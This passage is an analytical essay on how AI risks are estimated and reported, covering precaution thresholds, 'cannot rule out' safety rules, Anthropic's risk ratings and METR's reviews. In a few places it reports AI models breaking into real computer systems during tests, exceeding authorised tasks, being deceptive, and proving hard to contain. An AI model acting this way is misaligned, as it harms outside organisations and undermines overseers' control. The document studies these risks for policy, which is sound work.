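2. An estimate that is too low can lead to a catastrophe that a precaution would have prevented, while one that is too high can lead to an unnecessary precaution.
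3. The catastrophe would be much worse than the unnecessary precaution.
4. Therefore, assessors should report estimates that are more likely to be too high than too low.

US regulators have long argued about this when assessing chemicals that may cause cancer. In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, some members of a committee that studied the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defend the conclusion, arguing that the agency should choose assumptions that are scientifically plausible but lean towards overestimating the danger. They compare the agency to a traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take no time or 20 minutes. She will allow for the long queue because arriving late is much worse than arriving early.

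The third premise is true of many precautions. If a precaution costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1,000, reporting 5% instead of 0.5% wastes 15, while reporting 0.5% instead of 5% wastes 30. An unnecessary precaution wastes at most 20, but a missed one can waste up to 980. This supports Mandel and Barnes's view that overconfidence usually costs more than underconfidence, at least when the overconfidence consists of dismissing a risk. For the drastic halt, however, underconfidence costs more. Reporting 60% instead of 90% wastes 200, while reporting 90% instead of 60% wastes 100.

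### Counting caution twice

The argument is flawed because the threshold already accounts for the difference in stakes. The threshold for the second precaution is 2% because the harm from the catastrophe would be 50 times the cost of the precaution. If an assessor multiplies the estimate by ten because the stakes are high, the company will act whenever the real probability exceeds 0.2%, as if the catastrophe were ten times as bad as anyone believes.

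The traveller is being sensible for the same reason. She allows 20 minutes because missing the plane would be bad, and she need not believe the queue will be long. If her adviser has already doubled the figure to 40 minutes out of the same concern, she will end up counting that harm twice.

Hidden caution also grows quickly when an assessment has several steps, and readers can't tell from the final figure how much of it is caution. In *The Perils of Prudence*, their 1986 criticism of the EPA's methods, Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high.

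Unequal padding can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may increase the number of cancers. Padding tends to be largest where the evidence is weakest, so a government that compared padded estimates for AI with well-measured ones for road accidents would have the same problem.

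Defenders can fairly reply that an estimate that looks padded may just be the correct average. Uncertainty about small risks is usually lopsided, because a risk can be much larger than we think but can't be less than zero. The National Academies appendix calculates that if the middle estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average is about 14 times the middle estimate. Someone with that much uncertainty whose middle estimate for an AI disaster is one in 10,000 should therefore use about one in 700.

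But Nichols and Zeckhauser also recommend using the average. In one of their examples, a chemical's cancer risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000. The average is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the most likely figure but only about a fifth of the higher one. The two sides disagree about whether to go above the average, and lopsided uncertainty doesn't justify doing so.

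Defenders also expect science to discover more ways for a chemical to do harm than ways for people to resist it. If they are right, an honest estimate of the risk should take that evidence into account.

### False alarms

A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that people worry too much about crying wolf. If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, preventing one attack is worth as many as 99 false alarms. This holds only if the villagers still respond after that many false alarms.

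In Roulston and Smith's model, fewer people respond to warnings when the forecaster warns at low probabilities, because more of those warnings turn out to be false. For a precaution worth taking at a 1% probability, they found cases where the forecaster should wait until the probability reached about 30% before warning people. Waiting cut the average cost by more than half, because more people responded to the rarer warnings.

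They assumed this relationship between false alarms and compliance, and they say the real one is poorly understood. The benefit was also much smaller, below 5%, when high-probability forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Those conditions may be closer to the situation with AI catastrophe. Still, false alarms can do harm that the simple formula leaves out, and padding produces more of them.

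Critics of AI warnings remember earlier ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of new technology, called in an open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause again in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project began its criticism, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), by recalling the letter and observing that humans were still around. Three safe years are very weak evidence against a risk of a few percent this century, but they can make the next warning less persuasive.

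The damage was evidently limited. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They did so after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, so a new incident may influence people more than an old false alarm.

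### When the precaution does harm

Some precautions create dangers of their own, which weakens the argument for overstating risk, since that argument depends on unnecessary precautions doing little harm. A National Academies discussion of risk assessment gives the possible example of the US ban on the sweetener cyclamate, which led people to use more saccharin. If saccharin was more dangerous, the ban replaced one risk with a larger one.

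This is also the main difficulty for the precautionary principle. In its moderate form, the principle holds that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify delaying precautions. The threshold formula supports this, since it justifies many precautions at a probability of 2%, long before anyone has proof. Stronger forms forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle "offers no guidance at all", because acting and refraining both carry risks and a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both.

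Defenders of precaution reply that humanity could restart a paused AI project but could not recover from extinction. They may also deny that such a loss belongs on the same scale as ordinary ones. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* uses this point against the philosopher Martin Peterson's proof that the principle contradicts itself. The proof assumes that people can always trade ordinary losses against small enough changes in the chance of a fatal one, which someone who thinks the two are incomparable will reject. Rejecting this assumption avoids the contradiction but makes decisions harder, because a regulator still has to choose how much ordinary loss to accept.

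Delay can also be irreversible for the people who die during it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people alive today would live an average of 40 more years without it and 1,400 more if it is developed successfully. They would lose all 1,400 of those years in a fatal AI catastrophe, and 1,360 of them if the technology were never built. Under these assumptions, never building it gives people more expected years of life only if the probability of catastrophe is above 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

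That result depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and the only options in this first model are building superintelligence now or never building it. If future generations also counted, extinction would be an enormously greater loss, while a temporary delay would be hardly any worse. Bostrom notes that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

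McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligent AI gives people more time to make it safe but leaves them exposed for longer to other threats it might prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk if AI is a large part of it and to increase the total if AI is a small part. Someone who overstated only the risk from AI could wrongly conclude that delay would reduce the total risk.

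### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Counting future generations creates a problem, because almost any story about how the world might end then seems to justify a harmful precaution. Suppose extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and a precaution would do as much harm as a million deaths. The threshold for taking the precaution is then a probability of one in ten billion.

Nobody can tell whether a new kind of risk is above or below one in ten billion. Viscusi, Huber and Bell point out in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples. The opposite policy will also often pass the same test. Halting AI might prevent one extinction, but continuing might prevent another by helping people stop an asteroid. The decision then depends on which of two unmeasurable probabilities is larger. Rounding up for safety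 makes this problem worse, because an assessor who never reports less than one in a million gives every imaginable disaster at least 10,000 times the probability needed to pass the test.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The cut-off has to apply to the whole programme, because otherwise a company could divide a 1% risk among 10,000 experiments, each with a risk of about one in a million, and ignore them all. Another remedy is to demand a plausible account of how the disaster would happen before giving it any weight. This excludes most of the stories but relies on someone's judgment of what is plausible.

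People who worry about AI can reply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. With risks as large as the tournament's median estimates, many precautions are worth taking even if we count only people alive today.

### Keeping caution in the decision

Instead of padding their estimates, assessors can report their best estimate and leave decision-makers to add the caution. The US government's 1990 Regulatory Program took this position, according to an article from the Cato Institute. It called the choice of a safety margin a value judgment for the responsible officials, and said it was wrong to hide that judgment inside a scientific assessment.

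Officials can then be as cautious as they like. If they think the public dreads one kind of death more than another, they can give that kind more weight in L. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare this to a school that cares most about its weakest readers. The school should value those students' progress more highly, but it shouldn't exaggerate how well a reading programme works for them. Keeping the estimate separate from the weights also lets people with different values use the same estimate.

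This arrangement fails if the reader won't apply a sensible rule. Suppose a minister ignores every risk below 10%, and the evidence supports a risk of 5%. The safeguard under discussion costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, so it is worth buying at any risk above 2%. An honest report leads the minister to do nothing, which gives up an expected net benefit of 30. A false report of 12% would lead to the right decision.

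A false report works only if the assessor knows the minister's private threshold and nobody else relies on the figure. An official considering a different precaution, worth taking only if the risk is above 8%, would see the 12% and act when they shouldn't. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect policymakers to start discounting estimates if they learn the figures are inflated. An assessor would then have to inflate them further to get the same response.

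The assessor could instead report 5% and add that the safeguard is justified if the risk is above 2%. That gives the minister the missing rule without exaggerating the risk. If the message has to be a plain yes or no, as with a siren, someone must choose the threshold in advance, and they can set it low without misstating any probability. Some AI companies have rules like this, which require safeguards before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. If the minister ignores the assessor's advice, overstating the risk may still lead to a better decision in that case, but assessors can't do it routinely without losing the trust it depends on.

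### Waiting for more evidence

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. Often a third option is to wait for better evidence. Jewson and colleagues consider an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday, or wait for a better forecast on Friday and pay more to cancel then. The organiser should act early if

cost now < a × (cost later) + (1 − a) × r × L,

where a is the chance that the later forecast will justify cancelling, and r is the chance of bad weather if it doesn't. The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting.

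Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will cause a loss of 1,000. A safeguard costs 150 now, or 200 after a test. There is a 25% chance that the test will raise the estimate to 68%, and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 4%. The safeguard is worth buying today if the only alternative is never to buy it, because 20% is above the threshold of 15%. But waiting has an expected cost of only

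0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 80,

so the company should test first. The test is valuable because its result could change the decision. If the company would buy the safeguard after either result, it should buy it now at the lower price.

Waiting costs more than acting now if precautions become much harder to take later. If the later safeguard would cost 600, perhaps because customers will by then depend on the model, the expected cost of waiting rises to 180 and the company should act now. The calculation also assumes that the harm can't happen before the test results arrive. If it can, the case for acting now is stronger.

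Underconfidence can make waiting look better than it is. Suppose a halt costs 700 now and 850 in six months, when a test will show whether catastrophe is coming and so whether the halt is needed. If the evidence already supports a 90% chance of catastrophe, waiting has an expected cost of 0.9 × 850, or 765, and the halt should begin at once. An assessor who says 60% will put the expected cost of waiting at only 510, and so choose to wait. They expect to learn much more from the test than they will, because the evidence they have already contains most of what the test could reveal.

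People also disagree about what waiting means for AI. A company may want to continue development until someone proves it dangerous, while its critics want it to stop until someone proves it safe. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where people scale a technology up and see what happens, from learning by waiting, where understanding improves with time. Scaling up may reveal dangers that nobody would otherwise find, but in their model it can't be undone, whereas holding back keeps open the option of stopping later.

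Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that regulators limit how far a company may scale up in each period and revise the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. With such a limit, regulators don't have to choose once and for all between a halt and full speed.

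Whether a pause reduces risk depends on what people do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A month's pause helps if

m × A > w,

where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds risk.

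Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI. A one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual pace, lowers this to 40%. But nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. The model also includes rival developers only as a limit on how long a pause can last.

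The best time to pause is also uncertain. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly, since researchers can learn more from the system they are about to deploy. In Gan's 18-month main scenario, an earlier pause is better. But if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start moves to about the ninth month. With safety research at its usual pace, a pause that starts after about month 16 of the main scenario no longer reduces the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. An assessor who kept asking for more evidence until then would miss the whole period in which a pause could help.

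## How AI companies and evaluators report risks they cannot rule out

An AI company can avoid waiting too long for proof of danger by requiring proof of safety instead. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, took this approach. It required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold and any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one.

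The second condition is a "cannot rule out" rule. It can be written as

apply the safeguards if P(the model has crossed the threshold, given the test results) > ε,

where ε is a small probability that the company is willing to tolerate. It is a kind of decision threshold, set low because a missed danger would cost far more than an unnecessary safeguard. Companies usually leave ε unstated, and a model "sufficiently far below" a threshold could have a 1% chance of having crossed it, or a 10% chance.

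How often the rule applies depends on the tests as well as the models. Suppose evaluators think, before testing a new model, that there is a 20% chance it has crossed the threshold. They can choose between two tests, each of which correctly passes 90% of models that have not crossed it.

| Test | Share of dangerous models it catches | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 2.7% |
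| Weak | 60% | 10% |

If ε is 5%, a model that passes the weak test still needs the safeguards, but one that passes the good test does not. An evaluator who says "we can't rule it out" after the weak test is describing the evidence correctly, but would be underconfident if they still said 10% after the good test. Nearly every new model scores close to the top on a saturated test, so the result gives the evaluator almost no information and their estimate should stay near 20%.

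### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, though it had not determined that the model needed them. A model needs them if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic could not directly observe Claude Opus 4's ability to help with weapons work, so it relied on indirect evidence. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks chosen to stand in for that work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside specialists who tested the model found it qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections.

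The test results were only one reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it was still determining whether they were necessary. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold but had improved at some of the biological tasks. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use, and both reasons would apply even if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless.

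Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, for Claude Opus 4. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, was not near the ASL-3 threshold, so the rule led to different safeguards for two models assessed at about the same time.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. By October 2026 the company gave a stronger reason for them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that the company has very strong biological safeguards because it had seen concerning results when it tested how much its models help people with biological work. He added that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

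These findings support the safeguards on Anthropic's current models, but they don't show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold in 2025. Active Site's laboratory trial, which found that AI gave novices no clear benefit, is more relevant to that question because it used models from mid-2025. Even if Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic's decision was reasonable given what it knew in May 2025.

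The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had been cautious about what the model could do, but for those eleven months it wrongly assumed that the classifiers covered these chats.

### From "very low" to "low"

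Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. As in earlier reports, the company stated its conclusions about misalignment in words. The series began with a pilot report by Bowman and colleagues in October 2025, and Anthropic then published reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

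| Date | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |

In April the risk went up while the rating stayed the same, so each rating must cover a range of probabilities. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the move to "low" in August meant the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and calls the overall conclusion "kind of vibey".

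Imprecise words for probability cause more trouble when the estimates are multiplied. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it exists, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody would prevent. For severe undetected misalignment, one reader might take Anthropic's "very unlikely" to mean 1% and its "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean a 25% chance that nobody would stop the harm, which multiply to 0.25%. Another might take them to mean 5% and 45%, which multiply to 2.25%, nine times as much. Both readers would still have to account for the chance that the model never attempts anything catastrophic.

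Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) attributes the new rating to a series of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In that evaluation, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

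Despite these incidents, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz quotes this passage, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports it. Anthropic nevertheless chose "low" because it had become less certain.

Anthropic reported a more cautious rating than it thought the evidence supported, which looks like a clear case of underconfidence. The higher rating may still have been accurate, because doubt about an argument can be a good reason to raise a small estimate, as Ord and colleagues argued. Suppose the risk is one in 10,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1% if they are not. If the incidents raise the chance that the arguments are unsound from 1% to 10%, the total risk rises from 0.02% to 0.11%. The arguments, if sound, would still support "very low", but the best estimate would be more than five times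 as high. In that case "low" would be an accurate rating, and Anthropic would have been wrong to describe it as extra caution.

Mowshowitz gives a simpler reason why Anthropic could not have rated the overall risk "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than any of its parts. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

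### METR's two reviews

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

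A reviewer can agree with a conclusion while doubting the evidence offered for it. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the risk is low before reading the company's report. If the company's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher, a reassuring report should raise the reviewer's confidence only to 92%. If the methods would produce a reassuring report just 10% of the time when the risk is higher, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 99%. METR complained that Anthropic's methods might be closer to the first case.

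METR's reason for agreeing also becomes weaker as models improve, because it depends on what they can't do. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

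On 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated AI research. It had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

Models cross that threshold when their contribution to AI research doubles the pace of AI progress compared with its rate before they began to speed it up. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. A doubling would be only an early sign of the outcome Anthropic most fears, in which AI progress feeds on itself until it produces the equivalent of a thousandfold or greater increase in scale within a year.

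METR and Anthropic disagreed about how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The most anyone can honestly say may be that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold. But under a rule like the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4, that is enough to require action, because the model isn't known to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic's policy lists measures that it plans to complete by the time its models reach this threshold, including ambitious research on security and complete records of its critical AI development work. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing them all. If its models crossed the threshold in July, some of those measures are already late.

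### Doubt, rules and self-protection

Much of the uncertainty in these documents comes from weak tests and is justified. Anthropic's previous report rated the risk from automated research "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this rating. The tests had saturated, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By August the rating was "low", and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as noticeably less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated.

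A broader reason for doubt, according to Cotra, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests, so evaluators who rely on such tests should be unsure.

Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards to Opus 4 was mostly a precaution taken under a rule. Its statement that it had not determined whether the model needed them described how far the assessment had got, not how likely the danger was. Someone at Anthropic could have given a perfectly calibrated 3% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and still applied the safeguards.

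Anthropic has since gone further by avoiding the estimate altogether. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether each model was capable enough to need one. This gives up whatever those assessments could have revealed, but writing an unnecessary report does much less harm than missing a dangerous model.

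Hedging that protects the author is harder to identify. Accountability seems to have made Canadian intelligence analysts more cautious, and it could do the same to a company. After the cybersecurity incidents, "low" was safer for Anthropic than "very low", which critics would have quoted back at it if anything worse had happened. The explanation that uncertainty had increased is equally consistent with this motive and with honest doubt.

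But a company also protects itself by expressing too much certainty in a reassuring explanation. For example, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for a letter to Congress that blamed the break-ins on the faulty test set-up and played down the possibility that Claude's goals were misaligned. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

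The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic's ratings were too reassuring more often than they were too cautious. After finding the gap in its biological classifiers, the company raised its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August, six months after calling that model's risk "very low but not negligible". The break-in was not a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute the rating, but it does show that the company could miss serious misbehaviour for months.

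This evidence is lopsided because a company can discover its failures more easily than its overestimates of risk. No search of past transcripts could show that a risk rated "low" was in fact negligible.

### A record that could tell them apart

The most useful record of a "cannot rule out" rule would list every model to which the company applied it and whether each was later found to have crossed the threshold. The company would have to finish its assessments after the safeguards were in place, when it has little commercial reason to do so. Before finishing each assessment, it would also have to write down the probability that the model had crossed. If one of 20 models turned out to have crossed, evaluators who had said 30% for each were probably underconfident, while evaluators who had said 5% were well calibrated, and the other 19 models had safeguards they didn't need because the rule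 was cautious.

Such a record would be weaker evidence about whether ε was too low. If none of 20 flagged models had crossed the threshold, the true rate among such models could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate none of the 20 would cross it about one time in 20. Many companies would think it worth guarding against a 14% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon.

Verbal risk ratings need to be paired with forecasts that can be checked sooner. In its search for break-ins, for example, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Finally it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Before each search, the staff who wrote the risk ratings could have given a probability that it would turn up another incident, and they would have had their answer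 within weeks. Anthropic could also have predicted how often Mythos 5 would go beyond its task in the UK institute's evaluation, where it did so in 21% of the runs.

Tests with known answers would show whether evaluators' doubt is justified. For example, evaluators could try to pick out models that colleagues have secretly trained to misbehave. If they identified nearly all of these models but never put the probability that a model had been altered above 70%, they would be underconfident. If they did little better than chance, improving their tests would matter more than expressing more confidence.

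If an organisation overstates a risk to protect itself, its public estimate should be higher than the one its staff give privately. To check this, it could ask staff for anonymous probabilities before drafting a public statement, and publish both. If staff gave a median of 0.1% and the statement implied 2%, the organisation would have been protecting itself. If the figures were reversed, it would have been reassuring the public.

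### The costs of caution and of vagueness

A "cannot rule out" rule becomes less informative as it applies to more models. Suppose two of ten models are dangerous. If the rule flags four, including both dangerous ones, a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and evaluators know where to look first. If the rule flags all ten, the chance is 20%, the same as without the rule. The safeguards still protect people, but evaluators can no longer use the warning to decide which models to worry about. This is likely to happen as models improve, because tests saturate and, as Anthropic observed in 2025, determining the status of a model close to a threshold takes longer.

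Safeguards also burden legitimate users. Anthropic says classifiers will inevitably block some legitimate requests. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks one legitimate request in a thousand. It will then block about a thousand legitimate requests for every dangerous one, and many of the blocked legitimate requests will come from biologists and doctors.

Anthropic tried to limit this drawback by having its classifiers cover only biological weapons at first, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. It also lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions. The company describes the extra computing power that the classifiers need as moderate. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm an epidemic would do, so they are a reason to design safeguards carefully but only a weak reason to wait for proof of the risk.

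Hedged warnings may not change anything. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would need to make faster progress on reducing risk "if we are to keep risks low". It still rated the risk "very low", so a reader looking for a reason to stop would not have found one. Anthropic had raised the rating by August.

A warning has more effect if the company has already committed to a particular response. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz expects companies to loosen a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. He would prefer them to keep to their thresholds even when that seems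 pointless, because companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss a result.

### Shelving a model

Test results did stop an OpenAI release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

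The model failed OpenAI's standard, so OpenAI did not have to settle how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, did not establish whether Opus 4 was dangerous or safe. A clear failure is easier to act on than an inconclusive result, and easier to explain to customers waiting for the product.

The decision doesn't show whether OpenAI's standard was too strict, too lenient or about right, because nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if the public had used it. The same is true of any model a company holds back. A company that holds back its riskiest models will therefore have a record of outcomes only for the safer ones, and may conclude that it worries too much.

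Shelving one model also did not mean a long pause, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### What staff say in private

Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees are apparently much more worried than the official ratings suggest. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources say these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Several employees fear that executives will put profit before safety.

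This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's rating of "low". That rating covered the models the company had in mid-July, while the employees were talking in November about newer ones. They were also answering a different question, since a model might be too dangerous to give to millions of people but pose little risk of catastrophe inside the company. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

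The interviews also don't show how common these fears are. People who speak to a journalist about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or 60%. None of the interviewees gave a probability that anyone could compare with an official estimate.

AI companies and their staff have expressed some of their alarm publicly. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic has said it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay its releases.

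If the employees' fears are typical and well founded, a company is overconfident when it officially rates the risk as "low" for a model that its staff privately think may be uncontrollable. If the fears are not typical, the company could show this by anonymously surveying all its technical staff and publishing their estimates of the chance that a named model will cause a serious incident within six months.

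## What hedged estimates cost policymakers

An official who reads that a risk is "low" knows less than the person who chose the word. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their memo to Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The memo's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed.

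Gray later concluded that the vague wording had made the blunder possible. Nobody can confirm this, since Kennedy might have gone ahead even if he had seen the 30% figure, and after the failure both men had reasons to blame the wording. But the Chiefs had a usable estimate, and it never reached Kennedy.

Such misunderstandings are common. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which people put numbers on verbal phrases. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning of a phrase also depended on the event, and most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted meant a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain.

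### How much accuracy coarse language loses

Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers made on 380 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. They divided the probability scale into categories like those in US intelligence reports. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and compared the Brier scores before and after.

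Phrases such as "we assess" indicate only that a statement is probably true, so they create two categories, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. Rating confidence as low, moderate or high creates three categories. The official list of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", has seven, and the categories at either end are narrower than the rest. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on the median question.

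| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained teams | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Rounding worsened the best forecasters' scores the most in percentage terms, partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. A superforecaster who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625. Anyone who relies on the rounded forecast will be underconfident, even though the superforecaster was not.

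Rounding to seven equal categories slightly improved accuracy on the median question when forecasters other than the superforecasters gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, presumably because many of those forecasts were too extreme. But the rounding still reduced accuracy on average.

Training and teamwork increased the number of useful distinctions people could make, while education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. An organisation could therefore get more precise estimates from its existing staff.

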